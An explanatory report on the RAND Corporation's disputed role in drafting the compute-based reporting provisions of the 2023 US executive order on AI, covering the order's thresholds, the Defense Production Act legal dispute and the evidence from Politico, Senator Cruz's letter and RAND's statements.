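# RAND's role in shaping the 2023 US executive order on AI

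## What were the 2023 order and the RAND Corporation?

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Most of its 36 pages assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also required developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department. The dispute is about these reporting provisions. In December 2023 Politico, a Washington news outlet, reported that staff of the RAND Corporation had helped to draft them. RAND is a nonprofit research organization that has worked for the US military since the 1940s. In the months before the signing, it had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. This report's account of the Politico article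 comes only from later documents that cite it, mainly a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent to RAND's president in September 2024.

### How an executive order comes to be written

An executive order is a written instruction from a president that sets policy, usually for executive branch agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute generally defines them. An order has legal force only if the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president the power it uses. A later president can generally revoke it.

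John F. Kennedy set out the usual procedure for executive orders in a 1962 order. A draft can start with the president asking an official to write one, or with an agency that wants a policy it cannot impose on other agencies by itself. Either way, an official normally writes the first version. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's own staff, then sends it to the interested agencies. They comment on policy and law and argue over the exact wording, and three drafts with three rounds of comments are common. Lawyers at the Justice Department check the result. The White House staff secretary makes sure that the president's own offices agree, and the draft goes to the president for signature with a memo on any points of disagreement. Presidents seldom take a direct part before that.

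These steps are more custom than law. Kennedy's order attaches no consequence to skipping one, and presidents have issued important orders without following them, sometimes perhaps because the subject was sensitive or they feared leaks. Courts that review an order mostly consider whether its content is lawful and pay little attention to how it was made.

Outside advice has no fixed place in this sequence, and for the AI order it came from many sources. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story from the day of the signing, describes months of meetings. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden also questioned technology executives and civil society advocates on several occasions, while labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms AI was already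 causing. According to an aide cited in Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, former President Barack Obama contacted AI companies and advocacy groups and spoke with academics to inform the administration's approach. In that headline, "helped draft" covers outreach to experts and a conversation with Biden over lunch, so the phrase can mean much less than supplying text. The same caution applies when the phrase is used about RAND.

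Officials had reasons to want such help. Ben Buchanan, the former White House special advisor on AI, said in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, that technical knowledge greatly influences technology policy, whether it comes from someone in government or at a think tank. He said money and corporate lobbying also influence policy, in ways that are partly legitimate and partly corrosive.

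### The order as a whole

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles covering the safety of AI systems, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Under these principles, it assigns federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems for flaws. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had to run a trial of AI tools that find and fix weaknesses in government software. An official told reporters that the deadlines ran from 90 days to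 a year, with the safety and security items due first.

All the text that requires developers and cluster owners to report, including the size limits above which the duty applies, fits on one of the order's 36 pages. The rest of Section 4.2 covers foreign customers of American cloud companies and runs over the next two. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of* (2023), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order as one that applies mainly to government. Section 4.2 is the chief exception in the order's chapter on safety. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) begins its summary with the duty of large developers and cloud providers to share information with the government. Whoever shaped Section 4.2 therefore had much more influence over what the order asked of private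 companies than the section's length suggests.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gets most of the public credit for leading the work. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) credits him with leading the government-wide effort that produced the order. Common Sense Media was announcing his hiring and had reason to be generous, but Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* describes his role in much the same way. Buchanan had the job of coordinating the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Biden told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that the government could not work at its normal pace on this, and Zients relayed the demand for speed. Biden was also more involved than presidents usually are. Boak and O'Brien report that a last review in the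 Oval Office, four days before the signing, was meant to take 30 minutes and took 70.

Credit of this kind goes to the people who ran the process, so it doesn't show who wrote Section 4.2. A White House in a hurry could use text that someone else had already worked out, which makes outside drafting plausible but isn't evidence that it happened.

### Compute and operations

The reporting provisions sort AI models by compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. These models consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running huge quantities of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its output. The calculations are additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one operation.

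The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

Compute appealed to policymakers because it predicted how capable a model would be. In the interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan traced this conviction to 2018 to 2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. He argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power, and he joined the White House in 2021. The idea that AI policy should attend to compute therefore had support in the administration well before RAND began to press it in Congress. If RAND made a difference in 2023, it was more likely through particular mechanisms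 and wording than through the idea itself.

### RAND

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain the civilian scientists who had worked on the war. Its first report, that May, was a design for a satellite, more than a decade before anyone launched one. RAND, short for "research and development", split from Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit. It has since stopped calling itself a corporation because people took the word to mean a business. It is large for a think tank, with about 2,000 staff and annual revenue of more than half a billion dollars.

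Many of RAND's best-known studies concern nuclear deterrence, but it has also studied a wide range of other subjects. RAND's *Our History* describes work on communications networks that could survive a nuclear attack, which contributed to the design of the internet, and an experiment that enrolled 2,750 families in different health insurance plans to see how charges affect the use of care. RAND also did early work on artificial intelligence. Its researchers programmed a computer to play chess and tried to translate Russian by machine, and six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had first appeared as RAND reports.

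RAND's closest link to the government is the four federally funded research and development centers it runs. A federal agency funds the research at such a center over the long term, and an outside organization runs it under special rules meant to keep it independent. One of RAND's centers serves the Department of Homeland Security, one the Army, one the Air Force, and one the office of the defense secretary and other parts of the Pentagon. Some of their research is classified. RAND also takes money from state and local governments, foundations and individual donors. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely decide what it studies.

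In the same account of itself, RAND writes, "We do not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes." RAND researchers do, however, often recommend policies, as its president did before the Senate in March 2023. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), listed eight actions for national security agencies, including considering a regulatory framework for AI and requirements to track where high-performance computing hardware goes. According to a footnote, the opinions are his own and not RAND's. RAND distinguishes analysis that ends in a recommendation from advocacy for a policy, but outsiders may draw the line elsewhere.

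Jason Matheny became president of RAND on 5 July 2022, according to RAND's announcement (2022), after leading White House policy on technology and national security. RAND's introductory profile, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), lists three priorities: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and halting the decline of facts in public life. Asked about a legacy, Matheny hoped to have reduced the risk of human extinction, if only by a tiny fraction of a percent.

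AI became a much more prominent subject at RAND under Matheny, though RAND had studied it before; the 2023 testimony cites a 2020 RAND study of military AI. RAND set up a center for technology and security policy, whose founding director, Jeff Alstott, had also worked at the White House, according to the biography in SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). In October 2025 RAND merged it with a center on biological threats to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND says the merged center starts much of its research on its own initiative and relies on donors to fund that work. At the federal centers, a government client sponsors the work instead. This difference is why the identity of the donors matters to the dispute.

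### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports causes ranging from global health to disaster prevention. Its support for RAND falls under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024).

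Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some focus on cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Others give priority to catastrophic risks, including the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy has long been the largest funder of work on AI in this second group.

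### Timeline

- **8 March 2023:** Matheny testifies on AI before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.
- **April 2023:** Open Philanthropy makes a first gift to RAND for work on emerging technology.
- **22 June 2023:** Matheny appears before the House science committee, which published the witness's *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).
- **September 2023:** RAND testifies in Congress on AI again.
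- **October 2023:** Open Philanthropy makes a second gift.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs the order.
- **December 2023:** Politico reports that RAND staff helped to draft the reporting provisions.
- **13 September 2024:** Senator Cruz writes to Matheny with questions about RAND's part in the order (the Senate letter).
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order.

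## What did the reporting provisions require, and under what law?

Section 4.2 required companies to submit reports, but not to obtain a license, pass a test or hold back a model. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start demanding the reports. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. Republican officials and several policy groups argued that the law did not authorize these requirements.

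### Who had to report, and what

The developers' duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register defines these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, generally without people labeling it first, and work in many contexts. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that they do, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to stop users from using these abilities.

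A company had to report even if it had not yet trained anything, as long as it showed an intent to develop such a model. It had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected the training process, physically and digitally, from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it guarded them, since anyone who copied the weights would have the model. It also had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what it had done to meet safety objectives.

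Reporting was due to begin about six months before the federal standards agency's guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance came out, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Under Section 4.2, the companies or their contractors would do the testing and the government would get the results. *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's record of a March 2024 hearing, includes testimony from Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that developers had to submit to "government-run red teaming", which Section 4.2 does not require.

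The reporting duty for computing clusters applied to more people but required less information. Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, regardless of what they used it for. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), published eight days after the signing, named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose their work on future large models.

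### The interim thresholds

Biden left it to Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough. The department was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update its technical conditions regularly. Until it set them, the order's own figures applied:

| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold | Who had to report |
|---|---|---|
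| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The developer |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster |
| Training by foreign customers of American cloud companies | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the test above | The cloud company, once Commerce had issued regulations |

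The order does not explain how its drafters chose these numbers, although RAND had proposed some of its own. The thresholds also do not fit neatly with the definition. The reports concern dual-use foundation models, but the interim test for models considers only the number of operations and the type of data. *The AI Executive Order*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that the drafters probably assumed that any model above a threshold would also meet the definition. This reading is strained for biology, because a model that learns mainly from gene or protein sequences hardly learns from "broad data", and it could pass 10^23 operations with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

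Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. A cluster would need 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 such chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, it would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = one million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of full capacity because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% use, the same cluster would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

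A smaller cluster could still train a reportable model if it ran longer. With 25,000 of these chips at 40% use, a company would pass 10^26 operations in about 116 days. It would have to report the model but not the cluster. A cluster of 1,000 chips at 40% use would pass the much lower biological threshold in about three days.

The choice of chip rating could halve the number of chips needed to make a cluster reportable. Morrison Foerster cites a rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, at which about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. That rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the H100 performs about half as many operations per second, close to the round figure in the example. The order refers only to "theoretical maximum" capacity, so an owner with a cluster of 60,000 H100s could have argued either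 that it had to be reported or that it didn't.

No model known in 2023 appears to have reached 10^26 operations. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose training compute the company published, took 3.14 × 10^23, about 318 times less but still three times the biological threshold. Morrison Foerster cites a Time magazine report, based on an account from someone at a White House briefing, that an official there reportedly said the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation of leading ones. The account is third-hand, but it is consistent with the Commerce Department's later assessment. In a September 2024 proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the model and cluster thresholds.

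The same proposal shows how Commerce might have used its power to change the conditions. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models, left biological models to a separate survey and rewrote the test for clusters. The calculation of capacity would exclude sparsity, which settled the question about the H100. Networking would have to exceed 300 gigabits per second instead of 100, so fewer clusters would qualify. The proposal also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, which under the interim test would have let an owner avoid reporting 100,000 chips by splitting them between two sites. Morrison Foerster had expected some companies to build just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had done when it designed chips to fall just under the limits in US export controls.

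### Foreign cloud customers and synthetic DNA

Developers can rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning a cluster, so the rest of Section 4.2 dealt with foreigners who trained large models on American machines. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Many customers buy through foreign resellers, so the regulations also had to bar those resellers from offering the American service unless they reported the same information.

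A second set of proposed regulations, due within 180 days, would add a know-your-customer rule. Foreign resellers would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and keep records of the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the service. Commerce could exempt resellers with good security practices.

Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, cloud companies had to report a foreign customer's training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of reportable size. A foreign customer could therefore have rented 25,000 chips for four months and trained a model above the general threshold without the cloud company having to report it.

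These cloud provisions relied on a different law from the rest of Section 4.2, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The emergency, declared in April 2015, concerned malicious cyber activity. Trump had already applied it to cloud services in an order of 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Objections to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act therefore do not apply to the cloud provisions.

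Section 4.4 used a third method, federal research money, to guard against one route to a biological weapon. Companies make DNA and similar molecules on request, and a customer could buy the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen. The executive order gave the White House science office 180 days to set up a framework that would encourage these companies to screen purchases and customers. The framework had to include criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and a way to report suspicious activity to the authorities.

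Screening was voluntary for the manufacturers, but agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy from companies that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to test how well the screening worked and report each year. Biden could perhaps have made screening compulsory. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, cites a journal article that argues the health department could do so under a 2002 law on bioterrorism.

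### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, and three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, and federal agencies used it to obtain masks and ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Title III provides subsidies, loans and purchases to expand production. Title VII contains other powers, including Section 705, which allows the president to demand information. The executive order cites the Act as a whole without naming a section. LawAI inferred from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that the order relied mainly on Section 705, and the department's 2024 proposal cites that section as its authority.

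The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* entitles the president to obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. In 2003 Congress clarified that this includes studies of how well American industry can support national defense. An official with the authority to do so must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and no federal agency may already have adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would be minor for a company that can afford 100,000 AI chips, but the prison term could matter to its executives.

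The government may not publish information that a company asks it to keep confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense. This rule does not protect the information from theft. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, repeated a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports could give foreign attackers a list of targets. She also pointed out that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email the year before.

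Commerce has mostly used Section 705 to survey particular industries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sends companies mandatory questionnaires and writes an assessment from the answers. It finished one on the information and communications technology industry's supply chains in February 2022. According to LawAI, the bureau had last assessed the AI sector in 1994.

Such a survey describes an industry at one point in time, but Section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis" with no end date, which LawAI calls unusual. Commerce began with a conventional mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. It did not propose rules for ongoing reporting until September 2024. Under that proposal, companies would notify Commerce each quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned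 for the next six months. Commerce would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce estimated that reporting would take all the companies combined 5,000 hours a year. Even if only 15 companies shared that work, each would spend about 333 hours, a small burden for businesses of their size.

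The wording of Section 705 does not limit the president to a single request, and it expressly covers "the keeping of such records" as well as reports. But Commerce proposed to use the power in a new way, and a court might have given weight to decades of narrower practice.

### The dispute over the legal basis

Critics often objected that the Act exists to increase production, while Section 4.2 would restrain AI. Twenty state attorneys general took this view in a letter to the commerce secretary. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, who led the group, said the administration could not simply bypass Congress. At the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the letter's description of the order as "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

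Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, told the subcommittee that the Defense Production Act deals with threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. He argued that no such threat existed, since the United States led the world in AI and the White House seemed, if anything, to fear an oversupply. He also said that reports would not increase production.

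LawAI considers the production argument "legally dubious". The Act's wording supports this view, because section 705 gives the government power to collect information, and a study of what an industry can do for defense need not increase its output. Commerce also set out a link to production, arguing that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI and would need the most powerful models to stay competitive. To decide whether to stimulate the development of such models, Commerce said, the government had to know how many companies were building them and whether the models were reliable and secure.

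This reasoning is less convincing for some of the required information. Whether a model can copy itself or help a terrorist make a pathogen has more to do with public safety than military supply. Commerce replied that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who used such models. It could also point to the Act's definition of national defense, which has expanded to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

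The connection to defense also drew criticism. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* described the link between AI and national defense as "incredibly limited" and warned of a backdoor licensing regime. The first point looks weak given the military uses that Commerce listed, and the second goes beyond the text, which does not let any official refuse permission. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

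Mace argued that there was no emergency because the country was not at war. Even if AI was an emergency, Mace argued, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers would have no natural end. LawAI rejects this argument as well. Section 705 does not mention an emergency and applies as long as the Act is in force, and the Act's stated aims include meeting defense needs in peacetime. The cloud provisions did require a declared emergency, and the order cited one.

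Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal case against Section 4.2 in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Mehra accepts that the wording of Section 705 is broad but stresses that the information must help the government administer the Act itself. Mehra argues that the order addressed general social harms such as bias, fraud and job losses, which lie outside national defense. Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

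The brief's weakness is that the passages it quotes about labeling AI content and preventing social harms come from the order's opening sections, while Section 4.2 has its own statement of purpose, which refers to the availability of safe and reliable AI for national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so the disagreement is partly about how Biden justified the demand. The major questions argument is harder to dismiss, although a reporting duty on at most 15 companies is small for a major question.

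Supporters of the order often defended it without addressing its statutory basis. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that Congress had passed no AI law and that this failure almost required the president to act. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings likewise attributed the use of the Act to the lack of legislation. Congress's inaction may justify the order politically, but it does not give a president statutory power, so the legal case has to rest on Section 705.

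LawAI finds the public arguments against the order weak, but it calls this peacetime use of Section 705 aggressive and unusual, with "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach". It cites President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the Act in 1992 that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bush's remark has no legal force, and the 2003 amendment expressly allowed the kind of study he disliked. The concern about a demand with no end date remains. Chilson raised the related concern that the order offered no principle to limit such demands to AI. No one had challenged Section 4.2 in court when LawAI wrote.

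The Act might let the government do much more than require reports. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth probably had in mind Title I, which can compel a company to supply its products and is far more coercive than a demand for reports. Rozenshtein adds that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

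## What is the evidence that RAND helped to write the order?

RAND's spokespeople have acknowledged at least twice that it contributed to the order, so the dispute is about how much it contributed and in what form. The strongest claim, which Politico reported in December 2023, is that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts. Senator Cruz repeated it nine months later in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND gave a further account of its role in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a 2025 Fox News article about Matheny that another website reposted.

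| Claim | Who made it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| RAND assisted the White House in drafting the order | Matheny, apparently days before the signing | Politico, as relayed by Cruz |
| RAND staff provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4 | Politico, from a source that Cruz does not identify | Politico, as relayed by Cruz |
| RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions | A RAND spokesperson | Politico, as relayed by Cruz |
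| Matheny had "no role", and researchers gave technical expertise when policymakers asked | A RAND spokesperson | Fox News |

### The claims from Politico

Cruz's only source for his claims about who drafted the order was that Politico article. Fox News also relied on Politico when it wrote that RAND officials took part in writing the order, so its account does not independently confirm Cruz's.

Matheny's acknowledgment would be good evidence if its exact wording were available. He was in a position to know what his staff had done, and he apparently spoke before anyone had publicly criticized them for it. But Cruz did not quote him or say where he spoke, and "openly admitted" could describe a public speech or a remark to colleagues. The timing is not quite certain either, because Cruz's phrase "days before the President signed it" could date the admission, which is the more natural reading,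 or the help. If it dates the help, RAND was still helping with the draft in the last week of October, when Biden and his aides were completing it. And as with Obama, RAND could have helped with drafting without writing any of the text.

The claim about written drafts is more specific. According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had provided the drafts to help the White House. Cruz put only the word "substantial" in quotation marks. It presumably comes from the article, but he did not indicate whether the reporter or a source chose it, or whether Politico had seen a document, heard a recording or spoken to someone who knew about the drafts. This matters because only someone who had read the drafts could judge how long and how finished they were.

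Cruz did not name the scientist, who was probably Jeff Alstott, the founding director of RAND's technology and security center. The Debrief, a science and technology news site, called Alstott a senior information scientist in an article about a panel on the existential risks of AI, and Cruz's footnote cites a RAND question-and-answer feature on the same subject. The identification is an inference, because RAND may have had other senior information scientists. Alstott presented RAND's recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. If the identification is right, he also helped the White House with the order. Cruz mentioned the testimony in his next sentence and credited it to "a senior RAND official", but he did not say that the official and the scientist were the same person.

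Section 4, where Cruz placed most of RAND's work, includes not only the reporting provisions but also instructions on testing guidelines and a plan for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. DNA screening would have been a natural subject for RAND, which studies biological threats. Cruz's description would still hold if RAND had drafted text on that subject and officials had written all of Section 4.2. The usual summary, that RAND helped to draft the reporting provisions, is therefore more specific than what Cruz relayed. It is still plausible, because Matheny had urged the Senate in March 2023 to consider requirements for tracking high-performance computing hardware.

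### RAND's own account

The statement about "initial recommendations" is known only from Cruz's paraphrase, which he introduced by writing that the spokesperson "tried to minimize" RAND's work. It is still valuable evidence because RAND was responding to an article whose headline linked it to tech billionaires, so it had no reason to exaggerate its part in the order. Its contribution was probably at least as large as the spokesperson admitted.

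RAND had more reason to be cautious by the time Fox News asked, because Trump had revoked the order and the article presented Matheny as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI policy. An unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of placing people who shared his fears about AI in government and among its contractors. RAND's spokesperson rejected that description and said Matheny wanted to help the Trump administration shape its policies. The spokesperson also said that Matheny had played "no role" in crafting the Biden order, but that RAND's researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO".

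This denial is compatible with Matheny's earlier acknowledgment. The president of an organization as large as RAND can know that some of its staff are helping the White House, and say so in public, without working on the text himself. The two statements would conflict only if Matheny had described his own work, and Cruz did not write that he had. The denial also leaves open other kinds of involvement. "Crafting" is the article's word, and it need not cover hiring the researchers, setting their priorities or putting them in touch with former colleagues at the White House. But help from his staff is no evidence that Matheny did any of these things.

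"Initial recommendations" and "substantial" drafts are harder to reconcile. A recommendation states what a rule should do, for example that developers of very large models should report their training runs to the government, while a draft supplies the rule's text, with definitions, a threshold and a deadline. Still, one document can contain both, and "initial" refers to when RAND contributed, while "substantial" refers to how much. Both descriptions would be accurate if RAND had sent the White House several pages of proposed text early on and officials had then rewritten them. RAND would contradict Politico only if it meant that it had offered ideas and no text, and Cruz's paraphrase does not include that claim.

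RAND's later statement is milder than its first. The word "recommendations" in the first suggests that researchers told officials which threshold to choose, while "technical expertise and analysis" in the later one suggests that they explained what a given threshold would cover. The later wording fits better with RAND's description of itself as not advocating for specific policies. Both statements could be true, because officials who ask for expertise often want a recommendation too.

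The later statement also adds the claim that the researchers were responding to requests. If policymakers approached RAND, the episode looks more like ordinary consultation and less like an attempt by RAND to press its own agenda. But the claim comes from RAND, which benefits from it, and the spokesperson did not say who had asked. "Policymakers" could mean White House staff, agency officials or even members of Congress. The requests could also have come after RAND offered to help.

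### What White House officials have said

The officials who led the work have said much more about Biden than about who wrote the text. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on the day of the signing, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed recalled that Biden had watched a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI at Camp David. The story also describes Biden's June meeting with civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel and names the American Civil Liberties Union among the groups that met with the White House, but it does not mention RAND. This omission is weak evidence that RAND's part was small, because the reporters were writing about Biden's interest in AI and the pressures on the White House, not about who supplied the wording. Politico raised that question about six weeks later.

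*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) quotes Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, as telling ABC News that one of the administration's best tools was "listening to the experts". He listed civil society, tech innovators, scientists and former presidents. RAND researchers might count as scientists, but the list is too general to confirm that RAND was involved.

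The same article describes the Commerce and Homeland Security departments as taking the lead on recommendations for national security policy on AI. RAND runs a research center for Homeland Security, so its advice could have reached the White House through a department as well as directly. This possibility would fit RAND's reference to "policymakers", but it fits less well with Cruz's account, in which RAND provided its drafts to help the White House.

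Ben Buchanan coordinated the administration's actions on AI, so he was better placed than most to know who wrote the order. In December 2024 he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *International AI Policy* (2024). The interviewer passed on a remark that the order seemed to come from a different administration than its later memorandum on AI and national security. Buchanan replied that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people". He was defending the policy's consistency and had not been asked about outside help, so his reply does not rule out outside drafters. In the same answer, he praised Alondra Nelson and the White House science office for an earlier document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but he did not credit anyone in particular with the order.

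A year later, in the interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan described how outside ideas had entered another policy, the 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He said that many of the people involved had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, and that the hard part was getting the government to act on it. Researchers brought their ideas with them when they took government jobs, so no think tank had to send in a draft. Parts of the order could have come about the same way. If so, officials and RAND researchers might have written similar things because they had long held similar views.

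Matheny and Buchanan had worked together. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny hired Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown University to help with AI policy. Both men had come from the same Georgetown research center, which Matheny had founded. RAND's researchers therefore worked for someone who knew the White House's main AI adviser well, which would have made it easy for either side to contact the other.

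The documents don't show whether that contact produced any text. They concern Matheny's time in the White House, which ended in June 2022, 16 months before Biden signed the order, and the article discusses the chip restrictions in more detail than any other policy. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule in the job and had taken direction only from Biden and top White House aides. That could be true whether or not he read a draft from RAND.

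Matheny's own views on influence are also only suggestive. Fox News quotes a 2017 speech in which he told an effective altruism forum that even fairly junior government staff could have great influence, and that contractors and think tank experts could influence the government from outside. Critics treat the speech as a plan he later carried out. But most people who work at think tanks hope to influence policy, and a speech from six years earlier is not evidence about who wrote a particular section of the order.

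### Cruz's letter and its requests

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 and asked for documents and written answers by 27 September. He first asked for a detailed explanation of RAND's role in drafting the order. He also wanted the names of everyone at RAND, including fellows, contractors and consultants, who had worked on the order or advised anyone in the federal government about it before its publication. He made the same request for people RAND had hired from the government since the day Biden signed the order, and for people at RAND who had received pay from another organization since Biden took office.

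Cruz also asked about all of RAND's federal grants and contracts since January 2021 that related to AI or to false information. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), a summary from three days after the letter, reports two more requests, one for a list of meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023, and one for all documents and research that RAND had provided to the federal government since 20 January 2021.

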